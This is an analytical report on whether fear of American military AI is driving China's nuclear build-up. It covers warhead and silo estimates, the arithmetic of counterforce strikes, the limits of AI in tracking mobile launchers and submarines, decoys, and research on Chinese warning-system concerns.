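# Chinese Fears of US Military AI and China's Nuclear Posture

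## China's nuclear forces and the question in dispute

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for the next half-century kept one of the smallest arsenals among the recognised nuclear powers. It has more than doubled its warhead stockpile since 2019 and has been building about 350 new silos for long-range missiles since 2020. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged this expansion and has not explained it. Outside analysts have proposed several reasons, most of which concern American weapons: missile defences, accurate non-nuclear missiles, and a nuclear force several times the size of China's.

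Some analysts think China is also building up its nuclear forces for a newer reason, its fear of American military artificial intelligence (AI). This AI is mostly software that learns from large amounts of data to pick out targets, such as a missile truck in a satellite image or a submarine in a sonar recording. If the United States could find China's nuclear weapons this way, it might be able to destroy them before China could use them. These analysts think the fear already affects how many weapons China builds, where it puts them and how fast it could fire them. Others think the older reasons are enough to explain the build-up.

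### The basic terms

A state's nuclear posture is the size, types, basing and alert level of its nuclear forces, plus its declared rules for using them. China's nuclear forces belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles. The Central Military Commission, which heads the PLA, controls the warheads and gives any order to use them.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A state with a small force has reason to worry about losing it. Suppose the state has 18 missiles and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average about two survive, and the chance that none does is 15 percent (0.9 to the 18th power). With 100 missiles, ten survive on average, and the chance of losing them all is below one in 30,000. But if the attacker's chance of destroying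 each missile rises to 99 percent, only one of the 100 survives on average, there is a 37 percent chance that none does, and the state would need 1,000 missiles to get back to ten survivors. These figures are optimistic for the defender because they treat each missile's fate as independent, and a breakthrough that exposed every missile at once would make losing them all more likely.

How much damage counts as "unacceptable" is a judgement, and leaders have sometimes set the threshold low. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Hui Zhang, 2026) recounts from Chinese sources that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Donald Trump said in November 2026 that "you only need about ten". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes China's strategy as deterrence through "assured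 retaliation", meaning that China need not match an opponent's arsenal so long as some of its own weapons are sure to get through.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. For example, an American warhead aimed at a silo in the Gansu desert is a counterforce weapon. A non-nuclear missile can also serve this purpose if it is accurate enough and the target is soft enough, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher.

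No first use is China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has attacked it with them. If American conventional missiles sank a Chinese fleet off Taiwan, the pledge would rule out a nuclear reply. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The US Department of Defense also thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the survival of Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues nonetheless find little evidence that China has departed from the pledge.

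Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Two states are stable if each keeps missiles on submarines the other cannot find, because neither gains by striking first. If one learns to track the other's submarines, it may be tempted to strike, and the other may feel that it has to use its missiles or lose them. Governments also use the phrase in diplomacy. On 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents declared themselves "committed to maintaining strategic stability" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

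### From a small, slow force to a larger one

China's first leaders wanted nuclear weapons to resist nuclear blackmail, but they did not want many. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". In 1965 a party committee approved a plan for four types of missile, each with its own targets, from the short-range DF-2A to the DF-5, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) meant for the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat and the programme's main focus. In the 1980s, once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient. They stopped building it up and ended plutonium production for weapons. By Zhang's account, China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to an ally.

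The resulting posture was small and slow. China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, under central control, and planned to join them in a crisis. Its few DF-5 missiles were silo-based and liquid-fueled. As late as 2004, Jeffrey Lewis was writing about an estimate of "about 100 warheads," the figure that heads Arms Control Wonk's collection of posts, *Counting China's bombs*.

The changes since then came in pieces:

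- **2006–2007.** China introduced the DF-31, its first ICBM to combine solid fuel with a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. Solid fuel stays in the missile, so crews can launch quickly. The first version could not reach the continental United States. The DF-31A, fielded a year later, could reach most of it.
- **2015–2016.** China fielded a DF-5 with several warheads and the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Zhang also dates the decision on the scale of the new force to these years, when Xi Jinping was reorganising the military.
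- **2017–2018.** The air force regained a nuclear mission after decades without an active one.
- **2020–2021.** Construction began on three large silo fields in the northern deserts in March 2020, and outside analysts found them on satellite images the following year. The DF-41, a larger mobile ICBM, entered service. China's missile submarines began what the Pentagon calls "near-continuous" patrols.
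- **2024.** In September China fired an ICBM from Hainan Island in the first launch of its kind since 1980. In December it launched several in quick succession, a test that the Pentagon disclosed a year later and that Liang (2026) reported in the magazine *Arms Control Today*.

China's warhead stockpile grew along with its hardware. Zhang puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, and the Pentagon's count passed 400 in 2022, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024. The stockpile had been growing by an estimated 100 warheads a year since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Pentagon's December 2025 report kept the figure in the "low 600s" and noted slower production, according to Air Force Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025).

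### The forces in late 2026

The standard public estimate of China's nuclear arsenal comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, and is published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads in March 2025, perhaps 24 of them deployed. By July 2026 the federation had raised the total to about 620. The breakdown below groups the missile types in the *Bulletin*'s force table (2026).

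| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel ICBMs in the three new silo fields (DF-31B) | 320 | about 150 |
| Liquid-fuel ICBMs in silos (DF-5 family) | 23 | 71 |
| Mobile ICBMs (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Mobile intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | about 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads made for launchers still to enter service | – | 19 |
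| **Total** | **867** | **620** |

The new silos are the largest single change and the hardest to interpret. The fields lie at Yumen in Gansu province (120 silos), Hami in eastern Xinjiang (110) and Yulin, near Ordos (90), with the silos about three kilometres apart. China is building another 30 silos, for DF-5s, in mountains further south and east. Together the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs and equal about three-quarters of the American ICBM force. Many of the new silos may be empty. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they say this does not rule out the possibility. The Pentagon also estimates that China has 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles for them.

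Mobile launchers still carry more of the warheads that can reach the United States than the new silo fields do. In a crisis, the launchers would leave their garrisons or shelter in tunnels. The DF-26 missiles are for targets closer to China, such as Guam, and probably only a third of them have a nuclear role.

China has six Type 094 submarines, based on Hainan Island. By one estimate, the early boats were a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones, though the later boats are probably quieter. Their JL-3 missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the navy could best protect the submarines, but they could reach its north-western corner from the Bohai Sea, in the north. Satellite images showed all six submarines in port or at the shipyard on 8 March 2026, so the patrols are not continuous. The air force has one known nuclear brigade,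 whose bombers each carry a single large ballistic missile.

China differs most from the United States in readiness. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated with figures for 2026) counts 1,770 deployed American warheads, meaning warheads on missiles or at bases with the aircraft that would carry them. Of these, 1,670 are for long-range forces and 100 are shorter-range weapons. By the same count, China has 34 deployed warheads and another 586 in storage. The United States therefore has about 52 times as many deployed warheads as China, but about 6 times as many in its military stockpile (3,700 to 620). The figure of 34 is uncertain because it rests partly on what American officials have suggested in private about submarines on patrol. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International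 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is similarly tentative. It says that China "may now occasionally" mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

The total of 620 also warrants some caution. Kristensen and colleagues had to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos to reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 from the forces they could observe. Their estimate therefore does not independently confirm the Pentagon's.

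The Pentagon forecasts that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Growing from 620 in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require adding about 85 a year, which is close to the pace of the early 2020s but well above the recent pace. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads. Even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once projected for 2035, would be less than half of today's American stockpile.

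### The claim in four premises

The statement that fear of American AI is shaping China's nuclear posture consists of four linked claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. AI gives the United States, or could give it, a better chance of destroying China's nuclear forces.
2. Chinese experts believe this.
3. The leaders who decide on China's forces share the belief.
4. Without the belief, those leaders would have chosen a different posture.

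Premise 1 is about sensors, software and weapons, and engineers could in principle settle it. Premise 2 is about what Chinese specialists write and say, much of it public. Premise 3 is about a small group that deliberates in secret and whose membership has been changing. In 2023 the leadership dismissed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar, and then the defence minister. Premise 4 is a counterfactual about what China would have built if its leaders had not been afraid.

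The fear can influence China's nuclear posture even if premise 1 is false, because leaders act on what they believe and cannot easily check their beliefs about another country's secret programmes. American intelligence has also overestimated China's arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Any American plans based on the projection would have been a response to weapons that did not exist.

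A mistake in this direction is likely for two reasons. First, a government that underrates the threat may lose its deterrent, which is worse than wasting money by overrating it. Second, nuclear forces last a long time. Analysts expect China's missile submarines to serve for 30 to 40 years, so a planner ordering one in 2026 has to consider what American software will be able to find in the 2050s. That planner might agree with Kristensen and colleagues that not even a large nuclear power could today prevent some of China's missiles, dispersed in mountain tunnels, from surviving to retaliate, but the possibility expressed by "could give" in premise 1 would still be enough to cause worry.

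The right response to the fear still depends on whether premise 1 is true. Better information might calm a mistaken fear, but if the fear is well founded, talking will not help much and the United States would have to place concrete limits on its military.

Premise 2 is the easiest to document, but it does not establish the other premises. Articles by Chinese scholars show what those scholars think, or at least what they are willing to publish, but not whether Xi Jinping or the Central Military Commission read them or were persuaded. Some of the articles may have come after the decisions they seem to explain.

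Even if the leaders do share the belief, premise 4 can still fail. If they had already decided on 320 silos because of American missile defences, and an alarming briefing about AI left that plan unchanged, premises 2 and 3 would be true but the fear would not have affected the posture. If they had planned 200 silos and the briefing led them to build 320, premise 4 would be true and the fear would account for 120 of them. (These numbers are invented; nobody outside China knows the real ones.) Premise 4 is therefore a matter of degree, and AI fear could have caused part of the build-up even if it did not cause all of it.

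In an intermediate case, fear of US missile defence and fear of US military AI would each have been enough to lead China to build the same 320 silos. Premise 4 as worded is then false, because China would have built them all without the fear of AI, though it would be odd to call that fear irrelevant. This seems the right result for policy, since an American promise of restraint on military AI would not reduce the number of silos.

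The public evidence does not establish which of these possibilities is correct. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government repeated that it keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security", but did not define that minimum. It said it was improving early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its forces, and accused the United States of strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war. Liang found no explicit explanation in the white paper of the reasoning behind the changes to China's force. Zhang sees the build-up as a response to American counterforce and missile defences, but leaves open how much AI adds to the fear of counterforce.

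### Four parts of posture that fear might change

Premise 4 is also too coarse as long as "posture" is treated as a single thing, because a fear might change one part of China's posture and not the others.

The size of China's arsenal is probably the worst guide to its motives, though it gets the headlines. Building more missiles means more will survive an attack, however the attacker finds them, so a government would build more whether it was worried about AI or missile defence.

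Basing, meaning where the weapons are and whether they move, is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. AI that searches for hidden targets threatens mobile launchers and submarines first. It adds little to the danger facing silos, which analysts can already locate on commercial satellite images. A government that expected its mobile launchers to become visible might put some of its missiles in silos and rely on the number of silos and their concrete for protection. China did build silos, but it put them deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which would make sense even if it feared only conventional attack without AI. It has also kept adding mobile launchers, which is hard to explain if it thinks they will soon be easy to find.

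Alert level is how ready the weapons are to fire. China describes its peacetime level as "moderate" and keeps most warheads in storage. If leaders came to doubt that their missiles could stay hidden, they could compensate by making them quicker to launch. They could put warheads on missiles in peacetime or prepare for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. Unlike a silo field, the alert level can change in days, and outsiders may not notice.

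Outsiders can see less of China's own use of AI than of any other part of its nuclear forces, because satellites can photograph a silo under construction but not software. A military that feared its launchers would be found might use AI to plan where to hide them, to design better decoys, or to interpret data from its warning sensors faster than human crews can. It might also do all of that for ordinary reasons of efficiency.

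The four parts also follow different timelines, which limits what a particular fear can explain. Zhang dates the leadership's decision on the scale of the force to 2015–16. A fear that reached the leadership only in 2023 cannot have caused that decision, or the silos that crews started digging in March 2020. It could still affect how many of those silos China fills and whether the warheads stay in storage.

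## How AI could threaten missiles meant to survive a first strike

The idea that computers and sensors could expose a country's nuclear weapons is older than the current wave of AI. In the best-known version, *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that deterrence had long depended on the impossibility of destroying a whole arsenal in one strike, and that technology was now removing that protection. A state can protect its missiles by putting them in concrete silos, hiding them, or having so many that some are bound to survive. Lieber and Press thought that accurate warheads had made silos much less safe, better sensors were making missiles harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War had left fewer missiles to destroy.

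The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. The increase came from better navigation and guidance and had very little to do with AI. At the 2017 rate, two warheads per silo would succeed 99 percent of the time if their failures were independent. An attack on China's 350 new silos would then take 700 warheads, fewer than half of those the United States has deployed on long-range forces, and would leave three or four silos intact.

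AI matters more for the weapons that China hides, its mobile launchers and submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press pointed out that the United States now has radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. They listed AI as one of several advances that add to the effect of better sensors, rather than as a breakthrough in itself. They conceded that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

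### Finding mobile launchers

Once a launcher has left its garrison, an attacker has to see it, recognise it, track it and hit it before it gets away. AI could help most with recognition and tracking. Suppose a radar satellite records a truck-sized object on a road in Gansu, and a few minutes later another satellite picks up a short radio transmission from a valley nearby. Software could work out that the object probably sent the transmission, compare it with known launchers, predict its route and point a third satellite there. Human analysts can do this for one vehicle, but not for every large truck in western China at once. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes combining sources like this as one way AI could put second-strike forces under pressure.

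But the software can only work with what the sensors record. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) notes that camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land. Using 2021 weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, Fetter and Sankaran found only 64 hours in the year when a satellite could have photographed all four at once.

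Radar works at night and through cloud, so persistent tracking depends on it. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for finding mobile launchers. It would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given place only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth of the ground that a satellite in the 2007 design would have covered, so matching that system would take about 2,100 of them, at $10 billion to $21 billion. By the same crude scaling, coverage 75 percent of the time would take about 8,800 satellites and cost $44 billion to $88 billion. For comparison, SpaceX already had more than 5,800 Starlink communications satellites working in orbit by April 2024. The US Space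 Force is pursuing satellites that detect moving targets on the ground, according to *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*, from AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

Launchers are hard to recognize because they are so rare among other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran say that even software that mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a launcher only 0.01 percent of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If analysts could narrow the search to 10,000 vehicles per launcher, for example by watching the roads out of known garrisons, the same software would produce one false target for each real one. A second kind of sensor would reduce the number further, unless both misidentified the same vehicles.

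An experimental US Air Force program did much worse than that in a real test. The Air Force had trained it to spot a missile from a slanting angle, which it did well. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. A commander relying on that estimate would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

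Incomplete tracking could still be dangerous. As Fetter and Sankaran point out, an attacker that can see crews preparing to leave their garrisons may decide to strike before they leave. To see this, the attacker needs to watch a few dozen known places, which is much easier than following every launcher through the countryside.

### Tracking submarines

At sea, AI could help find submarines by picking faint signals out of the noise, combining reports from many sensors and suggesting where to search next. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that collected ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people do. He also describes sensors laid in advance in narrow waters that submarines have to pass through.

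He doubts that any of this will make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, and they are too small to carry much power or equipment. They also have trouble reporting what they find, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. He thinks it would take a very large number of sensors to find even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints.

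Physics also makes submarines hard to detect. A steel submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-shielded submarine at a few hundred metres, and that the best quantum sensors might manage a few kilometres, perhaps ten at the theoretical limit. At that sensitivity, natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are many times stronger than the signal, though better software might help to cancel them out. Radar satellites would not help either, because a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves on the surface.

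American submarines also benefit from being able to patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning that area once a day, with sensors that detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, would take 10,000 drones in the air at all times. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press's article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

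That objection does not help China much, because its submarines are noisier and have less room to hide. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, so by the same arithmetic about 120 drones could scan it once a day. But nobody has yet made the necessary sensor work at that range outside a laboratory, the Chinese navy defends those waters, and detecting a submarine once a day is not enough to track it. However, to get within range of the continental United States, a submarine there may have to leave through the Luzon Strait, where Fetter and Sankaran think a line of magnetic sensors might be useful. The United States would not need to search for submarines in port. Lieber and Press say that at times during the Cold War, long before modern AI, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

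### The time between finding and hitting

Horowitz's main doubt about attacking mobile launchers is that the attacker has to track all of them at the same time across a very large country, pass their positions to the forces that will strike, and wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers have moved. This doubt has little to do with AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green 2019) made much the same point seven years earlier.

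The sooner a strike arrives, the smaller the area in which a mobile launcher could be. A launcher moving at 60 km/h covers one kilometre a minute, so after *t* minutes it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π*t*² square kilometres. Suppose commanders take 30 minutes to decide on a strike and the missile takes another 30 minutes to fly. If AI cut the decision to 90 seconds, a figure that appears in Chinese discussion of American AI, the total delay would fall from 60 minutes to 31.5 and the area would shrink by about 72%.

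| Decision and flight | Delay since last known position | Radius | Area to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min decision, 30 min flight | 60 min | 60 km | 11,300 km² |
| 90 s decision, 30 min flight | 31.5 min | 31.5 km | 3,100 km² |
| 90 s decision, 10 min flight | 11.5 min | 11.5 km | 420 km² |
| Weapon gets a new position 1 min before impact | 1 min | 1 km | 3 km² |

Making the decision 20 times faster shrinks the area only by a factor of about 3.6. Even an instant decision would shrink it only by a factor of four, because the flight time would stay the same. The circles somewhat exaggerate the problem, since a heavy launcher mostly keeps to roads, but the ratios are roughly right.

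AI is already speeding up American military planning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used it for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, while nuclear applications are a lower priority. But planning is not the part of the process that matters most for threatening missiles meant to survive a first strike.

An attacker could try to destroy a mobile launcher by covering the whole area where it might be with nuclear warheads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them. At 36 warheads each, China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers would require about 4,750, more than the 3,700 in the entire American stockpile, though launchers close together could share some warheads. If every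 launcher were confined to one road, ten warheads each would total 1,320, which the United States has.

The better answer to Horowitz is a weapon that receives new instructions in flight. If the missile is sent the launcher's position a minute before impact, the area the launcher could be in is about a thousand times smaller than with a fast decision alone (last row of the table). The United States has not done this with its nuclear missiles because, as Fetter and Sankaran explain, an enemy might jam the link or even use it to divert the warhead. American ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. But the United States first deployed manoeuvring warheads in the 1980s, on the Pershing II missile, and the newer hypersonic gliders can turn earlier and further. The United States still lacks a large force of such missiles, a link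 that commanders trust, and tracking that can follow the launcher for half an hour without losing it. Horowitz thinks that assuming all of this "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

Moving the weapons closer is another option. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's essay on how a large lead in AI might make a disarming strike possible, says a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside China.

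Pimpale also thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because China keeps its mobile launchers in their garrisons then. The attacker would know where most of its targets were and would hardly need AI to find them. Horowitz explicitly excludes this case from his discussion of how well a defender can hide. AI-assisted tracking therefore matters most in a crisis, for instance over Taiwan, once China has sent its launchers out. China's leaders would also be watching most closely for an attack at that point.

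### Counting the survivors

To destroy a launcher, an attacker must see, recognise, track and hit it, and any of these steps can fail. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81 percent, and about 19 launchers in every 100 survive.

If the attacker does better than that and destroys each of 100 launchers with a probability of 0.95, five survive on average. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent, compared with 37 percent at a probability of 0.99, as in the earlier example of 100 missiles. An attacker would therefore need a probability above 0.99 for each launcher before it could expect to destroy all 100.

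But the launchers' chances of survival are not independent if one piece of software is used to find all of them. It will find nearly every launcher if it has learned to recognise China's camouflage, but could miss many otherwise. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the software works well and the attack destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99, and a 10 percent chance that it works badly and the probability is only 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95, so five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now about 33 percent, more than 50 times as high as before. In the extreme case, where the attack destroys either every launcher or none, that chance is 95 percent.

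The same correlation hurts the attacker when the software fails. In the 90–10 example, there is a one-in-ten chance that about 41 launchers survive, enough to destroy dozens of American cities. That risk would probably lead an American president to call off the attack, but a Chinese planner has more reason to focus on the 33 percent. The two could therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

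After a first strike, missile defence only has to stop the surviving missiles, a job *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes as mopping up. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing eight at each of five warheads would have about a 99 percent chance of stopping all five, if failures were independent and there were no decoys. Against 41 warheads, about 18 would get through. A defence that is ineffective against China's whole force might therefore look useful against the missiles left after a first strike. Better tracking of launchers makes the same interceptors more valuable, because fewer missiles survive for them to stop.

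The real odds are worse for the defence. The American interceptors that protect large areas cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres, while hypersonic gliders fly at 40 to 50 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran think this is probably the main reason Russia and China are building nuclear-armed gliders. Fetter and Sankaran also know of no workable plan for shooting down missiles as they lift off from deep inside China. A state could also deliver a nuclear weapon by torpedo or bomber, or smuggle it in.

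Pimpale considers present American defences grossly inadequate but thinks AI could make them so much cheaper to design and build that a superpower could afford about 100,000 orbital interceptors within its normal defence budget. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) are far more sceptical in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, which examines the space-based part of the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. They estimate that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, initially costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the United States would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. They also think Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. The two analyses differ mainly on whether AI will cut hardware prices by orders of magnitude, which nobody has shown it can do.

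### Decoys and disguises

China would adapt as the United States got better at finding its launchers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. A defender can build dummy launchers, hide real ones under camouflage or in tunnels, jam radar, and send orders by cable so there is no radio signal to detect. If every launcher had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would need ten times as many weapons or a way to tell the real launchers from the decoys.

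Disguising the real launcher can be cheaper. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the best satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. China's present ICBM launchers are large and distinctive, so it would probably have to design a smaller missile to do the same. Faking radio signals would be easier. Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one at little cost, with AI generating the traffic. They think it could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

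Image-recognition software can also misclassify an image because of changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have found that a pattern designed to fool one program often fools others trained separately, so the defender may not need a copy of the American software to fool it. Attempts to fix this weakness have not gone well. In 2020 a team of researchers defeated 13 recently proposed fixes, though they also concluded that no single attack works against every fix.

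Both sides would have trouble knowing whether their methods worked. China could keep its best decoys hidden until a war, so the United States could not test its software against them beforehand. In 1991 the United States had to modify the software of its Patriot missile defences eleven times before they worked against Iraqi missiles, which broke up in flight and scattered unexpected debris. A disarming nuclear strike would allow no second attempt. China, in turn, cannot test its decoys against American software it has never seen. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that advanced AI could help hide forces as much as find them, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, and that any lead might be short-lived and hard to measure.

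Pimpale disagrees about who would win this race. He accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but argues that a country well ahead in AI could find ways to defeat them faster than the defender could devise new defenses. He estimates that such a country would need two to five years to break out. Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable defender to be able to keep its missiles hidden, but they are less sure that it would trust its decoys enough to forgo a larger nuclear force.

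### What recent progress in AI changes

Much of the evidence for doubting the software is old by the standards of AI. The Air Force test dates from 2021 at the latest, and the study of the 13 defences from 2020. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 forecast, which has not come true, that progress in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would become unsustainable because it needs so much computing power. A program's failure when the camera angle changes is weak evidence of what the best American software can do in late 2026, though the public has no test results for the software that would search for Chinese launchers.

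AI has also progressed faster than some of the alarmed accounts assumed. Pimpale sets his scenario in 2032–38 and expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could already complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The models succeeded half the time, whereas Pimpale based his projection on an 80 percent success rate, but the gap is narrowing quickly.

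Better AI weakens some of the doubts more than others. It should produce fewer false targets, adapt faster to new camouflage and combine more sensors. It could also help engineers design cheaper satellites and missiles, which Horowitz does not really address because his article is about software built for specific tasks, not AI that does research. But AI would not change the flight time, the cloud cover or how magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance. Pimpale himself notes that however clever the AI becomes, waiting for people to run experiments would eventually slow it down. Similarly, a 30-minute flight limits the benefit of making a decision in 90 seconds.

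On the public evidence, the United States probably cannot now find and destroy all of China's mobile missiles once they have dispersed, and AI alone would not enable it to. It might be able to in the 2030s if it had thousands of radar satellites and a large force of missiles that take targeting updates in flight. China could observe most of this buildup by counting the satellites and watching the missile tests, and it would have several years to respond. But it might not notice an improvement in the software that recognises launchers, which could be installed on satellites already in orbit or on the ground computers that process their images.

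## The fear of missing an attack: false negatives

If China cannot be sure of hiding its missiles, it has a greater need for warning of an attack. A warning system can produce a false positive, which is a report of an attack when there is none, or a false negative, which is a real attack that the system or its operators fail to recognise in time. Making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely, so the people who design and run the system have to decide which they would rather risk.

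Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, made the best-known claim about how China sees this choice. In *Fear of False Negatives*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Saalman (2018) argued that Chinese analysts worry much more about missing an attack than about false alarms, while American analysts worry more about false alarms. She drew on 904 Chinese-language writings about AI and autonomy.

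### The 904 writings

Saalman called her work a "preliminary review". The writings she reviewed came from universities, military academies and state companies, including the China Electronics Technology Group, the Academy of Armoured Forces Engineering and the tactical weapons division of a large rocket developer. Most methodically examined ways to use AI to improve the PLA's existing equipment. They rarely used the dramatic language of Western accounts. When they mentioned a battlefield "singularity", they were usually describing an American idea.

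A year later, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection she edited for SIPRI, Saalman (2019) described the 904 items as technical and strategic articles, papers and books. They concentrated on diagnosing faults in equipment, on training and simulation, and on processing sensor data to give commanders a better picture of events. She did not think any of this was necessarily destabilising. Better reconnaissance might even make China less afraid of a surprise first strike.

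But she also saw assumptions about the United States behind the research. Chinese analysts, she wrote, were preoccupied with their systems' inability to identify, "much less counter, a stealthy and prompt precision strike". She had in mind American weapons such as spaceplanes and Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. As an example of Chinese doubts about early warning, she cited a 2012 article calling for China to build its strategic warning system faster. She found similar misgivings in Russia.

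According to Saalman, American analysts worry more about false alarms, whether accidental or deliberate. A good example is *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018), which the *Bulletin* published in the same month as Saalman's article. It opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false.

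Saalman's evidence is hard to weigh because she does not say in her 2019 account how she chose the 904 writings, how many of them discuss missed attacks, or how many discuss false alarms. She also drew the contrast between the two countries from "both official and unofficial documents", not only from the 904 writings.

Later writers have sometimes made the result sound firmer. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reports that the 904 writings were "primarily concerned with finding solutions for false negatives". That is hard to reconcile with Saalman's list of topics, in which only the sensor work has much to do with detecting an attack.

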